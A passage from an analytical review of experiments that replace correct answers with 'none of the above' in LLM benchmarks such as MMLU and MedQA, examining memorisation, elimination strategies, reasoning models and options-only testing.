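A general bias toward choosing "none of the above" could produce both results. If training made that option equally more attractive on every question, the model would switch to it mainly where it had been least confident. On MMLU, its less confident answers are more often wrong, so switching would do more good than harm. On GPQA, the model scores little better than chance and its right answers are mostly lucky guesses, so it would abandon them about as readily as its wrong ones. Scores on the original questions barely changed on either benchmark, so there is no sign that the model learned more about the subjects. Training may also have improved its ability to reject wrong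 options, but the bias alone could explain these results.

Tam and colleagues also read the ordinary model's answers and found that it avoided the phrase "none of the above". That means a good part of its low score on questions where "none of the above" was correct came from a tendency that training on a few thousand examples could change.

### Does the drop show memorisation?

Sánchez Salido and colleagues instead interpret the drop as a sign that models answer from memory. To test this, they compared MMLU, which is public and probably in training data, with UNED-Access 2024, a set of unpublished questions from a Spanish university's entrance exams. Professional translators had translated MMLU into Spanish and the entrance questions into English. After the researchers removed questions with options such as "all of the above", 13,346 MMLU questions and 950 entrance questions remained. They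 replaced the key in every question and tested 16 models without giving them solved examples or asking for a chain of thought.

The average relative drops were:

| Test | Original language | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (public) | 56.9% | 58.4% |
| UNED-Access 2024 (private) | 49.8% | 50.2% |

The best evidence for memorisation is the difference between the rows. With each test in its original language, 15 of the 16 models, all except Llama 2 7B, lost a larger share of their accuracy on the public test, MMLU. This would be expected if models had learned to associate MMLU questions with the text of their answers, since replacing that text would make the associations useless.

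But the two tests differ in more than whether their questions are public. Some of the entrance exam's questions have three options, and so fewer distractors to reject than MMLU's, which have four. An eliminator with r = 0.7 loses 46% of its accuracy on four-option items but only 33% on three-option ones, even if it has memorised nothing. MMLU also contains many single-best-answer items, about a fifth by the estimate of Elhady and colleagues. Sánchez Salido and colleagues filtered out options that clashed with their phrase but did not filter out single-best-answer items. If the entrance exam has fewer of these, that alone could explain a seven-point difference.

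Translation should be a cleaner test because it changes only the wording of the questions. If models rely on memorised wording, their scores should drop less on a translation, which they are less likely to have seen. Sánchez Salido and colleagues state in their abstract that the drops were larger in the original language, but in their averages the drops were larger in translation, by 1.6 points for MMLU and 0.4 points for the entrance exam.

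The difference is also too small to be evidence against memorisation. Most of the MMLU gap comes from one model, DeepSeek-R1-70B, and without it the averages are 59.5% and 59.7%. Measured in percentage points instead of relative drops, the drop is larger in the original language on MMLU but smaller on the entrance exam, so translation made no consistent difference. Models can transfer knowledge between languages, so they may have transferred memorised answers too.

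The argument is also flawed because memory need not make a keyed NOTA item harder. Someone who has memorised that the symbol for gold is Au can look for it, see that it is missing, and choose "none of the others". The item is harder only for someone who would recognise the right answer on the list but can't recall it unaided. A large drop could show that a model relies on recognition, but not whether it learned to recognise the answer from a leaked test or from a chemistry textbook.

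### Reasoning models lost less

The same experiment compared two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1-70B, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model. Each cell gives accuracy before and after the replacement.

| Model | MMLU, English | MMLU, Spanish | UNED, English | UNED, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% → 65% | 86% → 60% | 92% → 77% | 93% → 79% |
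| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% → 60% | 72% → 44% | 60% → 54% | 77% → 65% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% → 40% | 85% → 43% | 87% → 53% | 89% → 62% |

On the English MMLU, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are 3 points apart on the original questions but 25 points apart on the altered ones. A model that answers by elimination and has the same original scores would get at least 78% and 72%, respectively, on the altered questions. Both models score below these minimums, Claude by much more. DeepSeek-R1-70B, at 60%, is within the range that elimination allows.

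Sánchez Salido and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models do reason better. This is plausible, since a model that works through a problem at length is more likely to behave like a solver. But the reasoning models wrote out their thinking by default, and the researchers did not ask Claude to do the same. The comparison therefore does not separate the ability to reason from the opportunity to do so. Writing out the reasoning is not enough by itself, because the 28 models tested by Tam and colleagues wrote a chain of thought and still lost about half of their accuracy.

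They also call DeepSeek-R1-70B the most robust model because it has the smallest relative drop in English, but there are reasons for caution. Its drop on MMLU rises from 17% in English to 39% in Spanish, and o3-mini scores higher after the replacement in all four columns. DeepSeek-R1-70B's original scores on the entrance exam are 60% in one language and 77% in the other. No other model has a gap of more than 4 points, so something besides knowledge was probably affecting DeepSeek-R1-70B's answers.

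Relative drops can also make weak models look better than they are. Llama 2 7B has the third-smallest relative drop on the English MMLU, smaller than GPT-4o's. Its accuracy fell from 40% to 29%, while GPT-4o's fell from 84% to 58%. After correction for guessing, Llama 2 7B's accuracy fell from 20% to 5%.

### Mixed replacement

In the experiments so far, a bias toward or against "none of the above" could have raised or lowered a model's score a great deal. *WiCkeD*, the mixed test of Elhady and colleagues, limits this effect because the phrase is correct in only about one in k altered items, where k is the number of options. Their program leaves single-best-answer items unchanged and replaces a random option with the phrase in each remaining item. They made five such versions of each benchmark and averaged the results.

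The replacement experiments used six benchmarks: MMLU, two revisions of it called MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Redux, and tests of common sense, school science and resistance to popular misconceptions. Eighteen models with downloadable weights answered without a chain of thought, after seeing five solved examples. Average accuracy fell from 70.8% to 58.5%, and the drops for individual models ranged from 7 to 20 points. Larger models did not lose noticeably less than smaller ones.

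The previous section showed that an eliminator would lose nothing on such a test, and that a comparer that never chooses the phrase could lose about 11 points. The average is therefore compatible with models avoiding the phrase, but some individual results are not. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 74.0% to 48.3% on MMLU, a loss of nearly 26 points. About a fifth of MMLU was left unaltered, and the phrase was the correct answer in about a quarter of the rest, or 20% of all items. Even if the model had got all of those right before and wrong afterwards, it would have lost only about 20 points, so it must also have done worse on questions whose correct answer was still there, perhaps by choosing the phrase instead.

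MMLU-Pro had the smallest average drop, 6 points, compared with 12 for MMLU. Its questions have up to ten options, so "None of the above" is the correct answer much less often, and a model that avoids choosing it loses fewer points. Because the drop on a mixed test depends partly on the number of options, the smaller drop is not evidence that the models were better at rejecting options on MMLU-Pro.

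The test also changed how models compared. Qwen2.5-7B was only 2 points behind Llama 3.1 70B on the original benchmarks but 12 points behind on the altered ones. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had the smallest drop, 7 points, which Elhady and colleagues attribute to better reasoning. In this part of the experiment, however, it could not write out any reasoning before it answered. It also started from a lower score than Qwen2.5-7B, 60.8% against 74.7%, and was still slightly behind it after the replacement.

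### Chain of thought probably does help

Elhady and colleagues repeated the test with chain-of-thought reasoning, using 14 of the models and the three MMLU benchmarks. They report an average drop of 5.2 points, compared with 5.6 for direct answers, and conclude that the reasoning doesn't reduce the drop.

This comparison seems to contain an error. It gives an average altered score of 41.9% for direct answers, but in the paper's detailed results, these 14 models averaged about 41% on MMLU-Pro alone and about 50% over the three benchmarks. The figures for direct answers therefore seem to cover only MMLU-Pro, where drops are small. The average drop over all three benchmarks, calculated from the detailed results, is about 10 points for direct answers and 7.5 with a chain of thought.

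Even these numbers are uncertain. Many of the detailed scores for chain of thought are identical to those for direct answers, which is unlikely in separate runs. The direct prompts also contained five solved examples, while the chain-of-thought prompts contained none. The corrected comparison still suggests that a chain of thought helps, though it doesn't remove the drop.

The effect varied widely between models. With a chain of thought, the two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs lost only 2 to 2.5 points, and the instruction-trained versions of Qwen2.5 lost even less (1.4 and 1.7 points). The base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has no such training, lost 14.6 points. Elhady and colleagues compared individual answers and found that instruction-trained models were less likely to change a correct answer to a wrong one after the replacement, and sometimes corrected an earlier mistake.

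The paper also reports results for three commercial models using a chain of thought. Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 7.8 points. One of the other two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, lost about 4 points and the other about 8, but two tables in the paper are inconsistent about which lost more.

### Newer models

All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and there is much less evidence about their successors. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested ten models, most of them more recent. They asked each model to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the correct answer, and then to answer its own question. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.31, GPT-5.1 scored 0.20 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13.

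These low scores are weaker evidence than they look. The standard errors are between 0.15 and 0.21, which implies that each model answered only 10 to 20 of these questions, and GPT-5.2's result is indistinguishable from chance. A model could also fail by writing a bad question. If it left a correct option on the list and later chose it, that correct answer would count as inconsistent.

The newest models with results on a standard benchmark appear to be those tested by Eltahir and colleagues in September 2026. They used QuALITY, which tests reading rather than general knowledge. They removed the correct answer from two-fifths of the questions and included "none of these" as an option in every question. The models answered with little or no reasoning.

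| Model | Original accuracy | Chose "none" when the answer was missing | Chose "none" when the answer was there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% | 90% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 92% | 88% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 88% | 76% | 16% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 86% | 66% | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83% | 48% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70% | 62% | 27% |

The middle column shows accuracy on keyed NOTA items, where "none of the above" is the correct answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored only 6 points below its original score on these. It had more trouble with the other questions, where it rejected a correct answer 18% of the time and so can't have scored above 82%. The keyed items were by far the harder kind for the 28 older models, but the two strongest models here did worse on the other questions because they chose "none of these" too often.

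Some of this change comes from differences between the tests rather than from progress. The version of Qwen2.5-7B that Tam and colleagues tested lost about half its accuracy on MMLU items when "none of the above" was the correct answer, from 84% to 41%. On QuALITY, Qwen2.5-7B loses only about an eighth of its accuracy. QuALITY provides a passage that a model can check each option against. The phrase is also correct in 40% of these questions, so a model that chooses it freely does better than it would on a four-option mixed test. Measuring how much the newer models have improved would require testing them on the same MMLU items, with the phrase both as the key and as a distractor.

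## Replacement experiments on medical exam questions

Medical exam questions are often used to test language models, partly because people use the scores to judge whether the models are ready for clinical work. NOTA is awkward to use with many of these questions because they are single-best-answer items. The main medical experiments also use only items where NOTA is the correct answer, so they lack scores for NOTA as a distractor, which would help to separate weak elimination from a bias against the phrase.

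### Med-HALT

The first large medical test was part of *Med-HALT*, a study of language models' tendency to state false things confidently (hallucination). Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2023) collected 18,866 questions from medical exams in India, Spain, Taiwan and the United States, replaced the correct answer in each with "None of the above", and asked twelve models to choose an option and justify it.

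Llama 2 70B did best with 77.5%, and GPT-3.5 got only 27.6%. The paper gives no scores on the unaltered questions, so readers can't calculate any drop in accuracy. Some of the high scores are also hard to believe. Llama 2 7B scored 69.5%, though it is a small model that got only 40% of ordinary MMLU questions right in Sánchez Salido and colleagues' experiment. To reach 69.5% by elimination, it would have to reject every wrong option on that share of the questions, which would give it at least 77% on the originals.

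More likely, the model often chose "none of the above" without good reason, which scores well on a test where that is always the correct answer. Other results in the paper also look like repeated answers. Falcon 40B scored exactly 40.46% on each of three tasks that involved finding the titles or links of medical articles.

The chat versions of Llama 2 scored much lower than the base versions. Llama 2 70B, for example, scored 77.5%, and its chat version scored 15.0%. Pal and colleagues concluded that training models to follow instructions and chat made their hallucinations worse. But a quarter of the chat version's responses were in an unreadable format and counted as failures, and the rest of the difference could come from the chat version choosing "none of the above" less often.

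### Sixty-eight questions from a licensing exam

The best-known medical experiment is much smaller. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark drawn from the US medical licensing exam, and replaced each correct answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician then confirmed that this phrase was correct for 68 of the questions. Six models answered both versions of these 68 and were prompted to give a chain of thought, but were shown no solved examples.

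The last column below gives the lowest keyed score that elimination allows, assuming four options per question. It is not from the paper and is calculated as in the previous section.

| Model | Original | Keyed NOTA | Drop in points | Lowest keyed score for an eliminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DeepSeek-R1) | 92.65% | 83.82% | 8.82 | 85% |
| 2 (o3-mini) | 95.59% | 79.41% | 16.18 | 91% |
| 3 | 88.24% | 61.76% | 26.47 | 76% |
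| 4 | 92.65% | 58.82% | 33.82 | 85% |
| 5 | 85.29% | 48.53% | 36.76 | 71% |
| 6 (Llama 3.3 70B) | 80.88% | 42.65% | 38.24 | 62% |

These drops are in percentage points, although Bedi and colleagues call them "relative". The relative drops range from about 10% for DeepSeek-R1 to 47% for Llama 3.3 70B.

Models 3, 4 and 5 have no names in the table above because the paper is inconsistent about them. Its methods section lists them as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Their drops, in that order, are 26.47, 33.82 and 36.76 points in the paper's table, but 33.82, 36.76 and 26.47 in its text. The paper's table is sorted by size of drop, so perhaps someone sorted the rows and renumbered them, in which case GPT-4o had the smallest drop of the three. That would fit the results of Sánchez Salido and colleagues on MMLU, where GPT-4o lost much less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but this is weak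 evidence.

The confidence intervals have problems too. With 68 questions, the limits of a bootstrap interval (which comes from repeatedly resampling the questions) should normally be multiples of 1/68, but every printed limit is a multiple of 1/74. The interval for DeepSeek-R1, for example, runs from 2.70 to 18.92, or 2/74 to 14/74. The intervals may come from an earlier version of the test with 74 questions. According to the methods section, the researchers calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, but according to the note under the table, they used McNemar's test, which compares paired right and wrong answers.

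This matters mainly for the smallest drop. DeepSeek-R1 got six fewer questions right after the replacement. Bedi and colleagues report that even this drop was statistically significant, but its significance depends on one or two questions. By the exact version of McNemar's test, p is 0.03 if six answers went from right to wrong and none went the other way, but 0.07 if seven got worse and one got better.

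### Should a reasoner's accuracy stay the same?

Bedi and colleagues argue that if models truly reason, their performance "should remain consistent" after the replacement, because the questions still require the same clinical reasoning. They interpret a drop in performance as a sign that a model relies on pattern matching.

The argument works for a solver, who reads the case, reaches a diagnosis and looks for it in the list, but not for someone who reasons about the options. A student who correctly rules out two of the three wrong diagnoses is using sound clinical reasoning, yet can't justify choosing "none of the other answers".

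Other researchers have interpreted the same replacement almost the opposite way, treating thorough elimination as good reasoning. *A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics* replaced every correct answer with "None of the above" to test deductive reasoning, on the grounds that the test-taker has to rule out each of the other options.

So some drop is compatible with reasoning. If a model that answered by elimination scored 80.9% on the original questions, as Llama 3.3 70B did, and rejected each option independently, it would score about 64% after the replacement. That accounts for 17 of the 38 points Llama lost. For DeepSeek-R1, the same calculation gives a drop of 7 points, close to the 9 observed, and its keyed score is only one question below the minimum for elimination. The other five models fall 8 to 18 questions below their minimums, too many for partial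 knowledge to explain.

That still doesn't show that pattern matching is the explanation, because the models may have avoided the NOTA phrase, as Llama 3 8B did before Tam and colleagues retrained it. Bedi and colleagues didn't include items where NOTA was a wrong answer, so they can't tell how much of each drop came from this avoidance.

These objections don't much weaken the finding that the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, performed better. DeepSeek-R1 and model 4 both got 63 of the 68 original questions right, but after the replacement DeepSeek-R1 got 57 and model 4 got 40. The comparison is also fairer than the one by Sánchez Salido and colleagues, because all six models could reason in writing. But there were only two reasoning models and no distractor items, so these two may just have been more willing to choose the phrase.

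### A larger test with newer models

Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, asked how much a model's answers change when the same medical question appears in different formats. They used 1,259 questions from MedQA, 1,000 from MedMCQA (a set from Indian entrance exams) and 895 from the medical subjects of MMLU. Each question had seven versions:

- the original;
- the correct answer moved to position D;
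- the letters removed from the options;
- Roman numerals in place of the letters;
- an instruction to select the three incorrect options;
- the correct answer replaced by "None of the provided options";
- no options at all, with the question reworded so that it could stand alone.

The replacement caused the largest drop for all eleven models. Moving the correct answer to D or removing the letters cost GPT-5-mini about 1 point or less, while the replacement cost it 26.5. These are some of the results, averaged over the three sources:

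| Model | Original | Keyed NOTA | Drop in points | Selecting the three wrong options | No options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.6% | 64.1% | 26.5 | 90.1% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.9% | 55.2% | 33.7 | 82.2% | 84.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.1% | 63.5% | 23.6 | 86.0% | 83.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 82.3% | 54.4% | 27.9 | 80.5% | 78.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.4% | 42.0% | 40.4 | 73.8% | 79.9% |
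| Llama3-Med42-8B (medical) | 65.4% | 29.4% | 36.0 | 47.5% | 72.0% |
| MediPhi-3.8B (medical) | 62.6% | 25.1% | 37.5 | 47.2% | 72.1% |
| MedGemma-4B (medical) | 64.6% | 5.9% | 58.7 | 40.7% | 69.9% |

The first four are reasoning models from 2025, so accuracy still drops substantially in models newer than those Bedi and colleagues tested. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash ran on a low reasoning setting to save money, which may have lowered their scores. The reasoning models again did better than a non-reasoning model with similar knowledge. GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.3 70B score about the same on the original questions, but GPT-OSS-20B scores 12 points higher after the replacement.

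Both teams tested Llama 3.3 70B on MedQA, so its results also provide a check on the small sample of Bedi and colleagues. Its score fell from 80.9% to 42.6% on their 68 questions and from 83.1% to 41.7% on the 1,259 questions of Cocchieri and colleagues. No clinician had checked the larger set for questions with a defensible second choice. Since the model's scores after the replacement were almost the same on both sets, such questions probably don't explain most of its drop, although 68 questions allow only a rough comparison.

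GPT-5-mini selected the three wrong options correctly on 90.1% of the questions, so one might expect it to reject the same three when the correct answer is missing. But in the selection task the correct answer is still on the list, and a model can find it and name the other three without judging any of them. (This score may also be wrong. GPT-5-mini has a surprisingly low 80.8% with Roman numerals, which Cocchieri and colleagues elsewhere call often the most stable format, so the paper may have swapped the two results.)

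All three medical models scored lower on the keyed NOTA items than the general models they were built on. MedGemma-4B scored 5.9% and its general counterpart, Gemma 3 4B, scored 15.0%, even though MedGemma scored 9 points higher on the original questions. Cocchieri and colleagues suggest that medical training makes a model assume that one of the options must be correct. MedGemma's results are close to those expected from a comparer, which never chooses "none of the above".

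### Could the models have produced the missing answers?

The last column of the table seems to show that the models had the knowledge they needed. GPT-5-mini answered 85.8% of the questions correctly without seeing any options. If it had chosen the phrase whenever the answer it produced was missing from the options, it would have scored at least 85.8% on the keyed NOTA items. It scored 64.1%, so on at least a fifth of the questions it could apparently produce the correct answer but didn't choose the phrase when that answer was absent.

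Another experiment casts doubt on these high scores without options. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) removed the options from 2,576 questions, most of them also from MedQA and MedMCQA, and the average accuracy of twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Every model lost roughly 24 points or more, including GPT-OSS-20B, which lost less than 4 points in *ReMedQA*.

The two teams prepared the questions and marked the answers differently. Cocchieri and colleagues rewrote the questions and dropped those that made no sense without their options, which removed over a quarter of MedMCQA but only 14 questions from MedQA. Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the options, which makes the test unfair for any question that depends on them. But Cocchieri and colleagues had a language model match each free answer to the nearest option, so a vague answer could be marked correct, whereas Nananukul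 and Kejriwal had a model compare each answer with the correct one.

The true figure is probably between the two, and the meaning of the drops depends on it. If models can produce about 85% of the answers without seeing the options, scores near 60% on keyed NOTA items mean that they are not applying knowledge they have. If they can produce only half, those scores are no lower than solving alone would produce, and the ordinary multiple-choice scores depend heavily on recognising the answer or eliminating the alternatives.

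### Had the models memorised the questions?

MedQA and MedMCQA are public, so models have probably seen many of the questions during training. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested for this by showing each model only the options and asking it to reconstruct the question. Another language model judged whether the reconstruction matched the original. The best model succeeded on 26.8% of the questions and the worst on 9.3%.

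They then compared accuracy on the questions that each model could and couldn't reconstruct:

| | Could reconstruct | Could not reconstruct | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| With options | 88.4% | 81.0% | 7.4 |
| Without options | 62.9% | 48.4% | 14.5 |

The models scored 81.0% on questions they couldn't reconstruct, so memorised questions are unlikely to be responsible for most of the high scores. Even if memory explained the whole 7.4-point difference between these questions and the ones they could reconstruct, removing that advantage would lower the overall average only from 82.3% to 81.0%.

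Nananukul and Kejriwal note that the advantage of reconstructable questions doubles when the options are absent. The doubling may only reflect the percentage-point scale, rather than memory mattering more when a model has to recall the answer. Differences in percentage points shrink as scores approach 100%. In terms of odds (the number of right answers for each wrong one), the advantage is about 1.8 to 1 both with and without options.

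The advantage may not come from memory, since easy questions are probably easier both to answer and to reconstruct. The reconstructions that the judge accepted contained on average only 18.5% of the original question's words, with rarer words weighted more heavily, so a model could often have inferred the topic from the options. Reconstruction could also miss questions a model has memorised, because the model might recognise a question without being able to reconstruct it from four short answers.

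The results therefore make it unlikely that memorised questions explain most of a model's ordinary score. They are weaker evidence about the drop on altered questions, because Nananukul and Kejriwal didn't use NOTA. A more direct test would be whether the drop is larger on questions that a model can reconstruct. The results also don't rule out the broader kind of pattern matching that concerned Bedi and colleagues, such as linking a set of symptoms to a familiar diagnosis without having seen that question.

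### A challenge to the pattern-matching explanation

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) come closest to a published reply to Bedi and colleagues. In *CLEAR*, they tested 17 models on MedQA, MedMCQA and a set of difficult real cases from the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. All the models did worse when "None of the Above" replaced the correct answer. On the real cases with four options, GPT-4o correctly chose it about 30% of the time and GPT-5.2 about 50%. GPT-5.2 scored over 90% on MedQA when it chose between the correct answer and a single wrong one.

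Guo and colleagues dispute that pattern matching is the whole explanation, because models were less likely to reject the same wrong options when the alternative was "I don't know" or "I need assistance" instead of "None of the Above". They suspect that training models to be helpful makes them less likely to withhold an answer. The comparison suggests that wording matters, as Tam and colleagues also found, but "I don't know" does not fit cases where a model has confidently ruled out every option.

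They also varied the number of wrong options from one to three. On the real cases, each extra option lowered the rate of choosing "None of the Above" nearly twice as fast as it lowered ordinary accuracy. Guo and colleagues interpret this as growing avoidance of the phrase, but simple elimination predicts much the same. If a model recognises 90% of wrong options, going from one wrong option to three lowers its score from 90% to 73% when "None of the Above" is correct and from 95% to 86% on ordinary questions, so the first fall is 1.9 times as large. This ratio never exceeds two in the simple model of elimination, but GPT-5.2's was between three and four, which needs some further explanation.

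Asking for a chain of thought raised the rate of choosing the phrase by 8.5 points on MedMCQA, 4.0 on MedQA and 2.4 on the real cases. These gains were small, but they exceeded the change in ordinary accuracy, which rose by less than 1 point on MedMCQA and MedQA and fell by 2 points on the real cases.

Guo and colleagues conclude that the gap between ordinary accuracy and keyed accuracy widens as models get larger. Part of this widening is unavoidable, because their smallest models were close to guessing on the original questions and had little accuracy to lose. They also state in their discussion that GPT-5.2 had the lowest abstention rate of any model, which conflicts with their finding that it chose "None of the Above" more often than GPT-4o.

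*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found another exception to the usual drop. Accuracy fell substantially for most models when no correct answer was present, but Med-Phi, a small medical model, improved in Polish, scoring over 50%. It didn't improve in English, its strongest language. The researchers suspect a bias from its training, which is more plausible than a special ability to reject wrong answers in Polish.

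## Experiments that hide the question, delay the options or read option probabilities

The size of an accuracy drop often doesn't show how a model was answering. Other experiments test elimination more directly by controlling what the model sees and when. If researchers hide the question, any accuracy above chance has to come from the options. If they withhold the options until the model has written an answer, it can't have reached that answer by elimination. If they show the model one option at a time, they can find out which wrong options it would reject.

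Raman and colleagues ran the largest study of this kind, with 27 models and 15 benchmarks. These are its main formats, applied to the question about gold:

| Format | What the model sees | Where a right answer can come from |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | The question | Recalling or working out "Au" |
| Question with options | The question and the four symbols together | Any method |
| Options only | The four symbols | Clues in the options, or luck |
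| Two-stage | The question, then the four symbols once it has written an answer | Its own answer, or the options if that answer isn't listed |

### Answering without the question

Models can often pick the right option without seeing the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models only the options from three benchmarks: MMLU, a school science test called ARC, and HellaSwag, where the task is to choose how a short description continues. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the model beat a program that always picks the most common answer letter. The biggest gain was on HellaSwag, where Llama 2 70B scored 58.5%, 33 points above that program. People wrote HellaSwag's correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have given the answers away.

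Newer models can also pick correct answers without seeing the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested twelve models on ARC, MMLU and a set of graduate-level questions. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC from the options alone.

Harder distractors don't reliably stop models from answering correctly without the question. MMLU-Pro has more options and more difficult distractors than MMLU, but Raman and colleagues found that most non-reasoning models scored 5% to 10% on its options alone, after correction for guessing. Reasoning models scored higher on MMLU-Pro's options alone than non-reasoning models did on MMLU's.

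Every reasoning model in that study beat every non-reasoning model in the options-only format. The best, Qwen3-32B, scored 13 points above chance. One possible cause is that developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers. Guo, Ge and colleagues warn in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* that doing this with multiple-choice questions can reward guessing or simple elimination.

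But reasoning models also tend to be newer and to differ from other models in many ways. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger made a cleaner comparison by having the same models answer with and without reasoning. When the models saw only the options, reasoning improved accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with at least 25 when they could see the question. Letting GPT-5 Mini reason for longer helped only slightly. Reasoning itself therefore probably explains only part of the advantage that Raman and colleagues found.

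Memorisation could also explain these scores. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger tested for it by showing models the question with four identical copies of the correct answer, with four blank options, or with no options. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could do better than chance. The models beat the baseline only once, and barely. They are therefore unlikely to have remembered letters, but they could still have remembered that a particular phrase was the correct answer to some question.

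### What a model can infer from the options

Some of the information is in how the options relate to each other. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger hid the question and showed models one option at a time, asking whether it was correct. The models did worse on ARC and MMLU than when they saw all the options together, also without the question. For example, an even number among three odd ones stands out only if the others are visible.

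A model may also be able to infer the hidden question from the options. The same researchers had Llama 2 70B write a question to fit each set of ARC options and then answer it. They examined 43 cases in which the invented question had an answer among the options and the model picked the correct option. In 42% of these, the invented question meant the same as the original. The two questions never matched in the cases they checked where the model picked a wrong option.

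Balepur, Desai and Rudinger found the same strategy in the reasoning of newer models. They read 180 chains of thought that three models had written while answering ARC items without the questions. When a model guessed at the question and then chose the correct option, its guess matched the original question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong option. One model, given the options oil, coal, trees and aluminium, guessed that the question asked for a renewable resource and chose trees.

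Researchers disagree about what this ability means. Nananukul and Kejriwal treat reconstructing a medical question from its options as a sign that the model might have memorised it. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger treat it mainly as reasoning, though they accept they can't rule out leaked questions. None of the guesses matched an original word for word, which is some evidence against simple recall, but a model could remember a question but not its exact wording.

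The chains of thought also described recalling facts about the options, looking for patterns and discarding options that were false in themselves. For example, one model rejected a food chain because spiders eat insects, not grass. Other strategies were much less sound, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number on the list.

These findings support the view that a high options-only score isn't necessarily a fault in the model or the benchmark. Choosing trees in the example above requires knowing that trees are renewable, which is presumably what the question was testing. Students with partial knowledge make similar inferences in exams. On this view, researchers need to look at how the model achieved its score.

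One example in the same paper has a clearly flawed question, about what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat). The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

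The chains of thought are weaker evidence for elimination in particular. Models that described eliminating options were not significantly more likely to be right. A written chain of thought also may not describe how the model reached its answer. In one of several checks, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger found that GPT-5 could identify the option a model had chosen from the text more than 90% of the time. But a justification invented after the model had chosen its answer would also pass that check.

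### Seeing the options before or after reasoning

In real tests the question is visible, so how much the options add to it matters more. Raman and colleagues removed questions that make no sense without their options, then compared models' scores on the rest with and without the options. They report that models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with the options than in free text, and that the gap was even larger for reasoning models. But the gap must have been smaller for OpenAI's o3, which scored 77.34% in free text and so could gain less than 23 points.

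Guessing accounts for part of the gap. If o3 guessed among four options whenever its free-text answer was wrong, its score would rise to 77.34 + 22.66 × ¼, or about 83%. Nearly every model still did better than this when given the options.

A model can also benefit by choosing the option closest to its own wrong answer. This happened in about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model was wrong in free text but right with the options. The rate was much higher for some other models, reaching 86% for Gemma 3 12B.

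To isolate what a model gains from considering the options and the question together, Raman and colleagues used the two-stage format as the point of comparison. The model reasons about the question, writes an answer, and then chooses an option without further reasoning. Their measure is

exploitation = (question with options − options only) − (two-stage − 1/k)

Suppose each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25%. A model scores 90% with the question and options together, 35% with only the options and 70% in two stages. Its exploitation is (90 − 35) − (70 − 25) = 10 points. The model scored 20 points higher when it saw the options from the start. The formula attributes 10 of these points to clues in the options alone and 10 to using the options together with the question.

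This probably understates the second part. Clues in the options help mainly on questions where the model would otherwise have to guess. If the model in this example knew 60% of the answers and guessed the rest, clues that raised its success at guessing from 25% to 35% would add only 4 points to its score. The other 16 points would come from using the options and the question together.

All but one of the models had positive exploitation. The Qwen3 models, whose reasoning the researchers could switch off for the second stage, had higher exploitation than any non-reasoning model. The measure doesn't work well for models whose reasoning can't be switched off, because they reason again when the options appear. Those models did better in two stages than when they received the question and options together.

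However, positive exploitation isn't proof of elimination. A model could also substitute each option into an equation, use the options to work out what an ambiguous question means, or recognise an answer it couldn't recall. Only some of these methods involve rejecting options.

The size of the gap also depends on how researchers mark free-text answers. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) had four small models answer 1,140 MMLU questions without seeing the options. They then matched each answer to an option in two ways, by asking the same model to do it and by using software that compares the wording.

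| Model | Options visible from the start | Answer first, matched by the model | Answer first, matched by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 81.6% | 46.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 83.1% | 44.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 68.5% | 40.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1% | 59.4% | 37.4% |

Hiding the options seems to lower GPT-4.1 mini's score by 35 points with one matching method and hardly at all with the other. The larger drop is mostly due to marking errors, because the software often marked right answers wrong when they were worded differently. But the smaller drop may understate the effect of hiding the options, because a model that sees its answer isn't listed can still eliminate options or guess at the matching stage.

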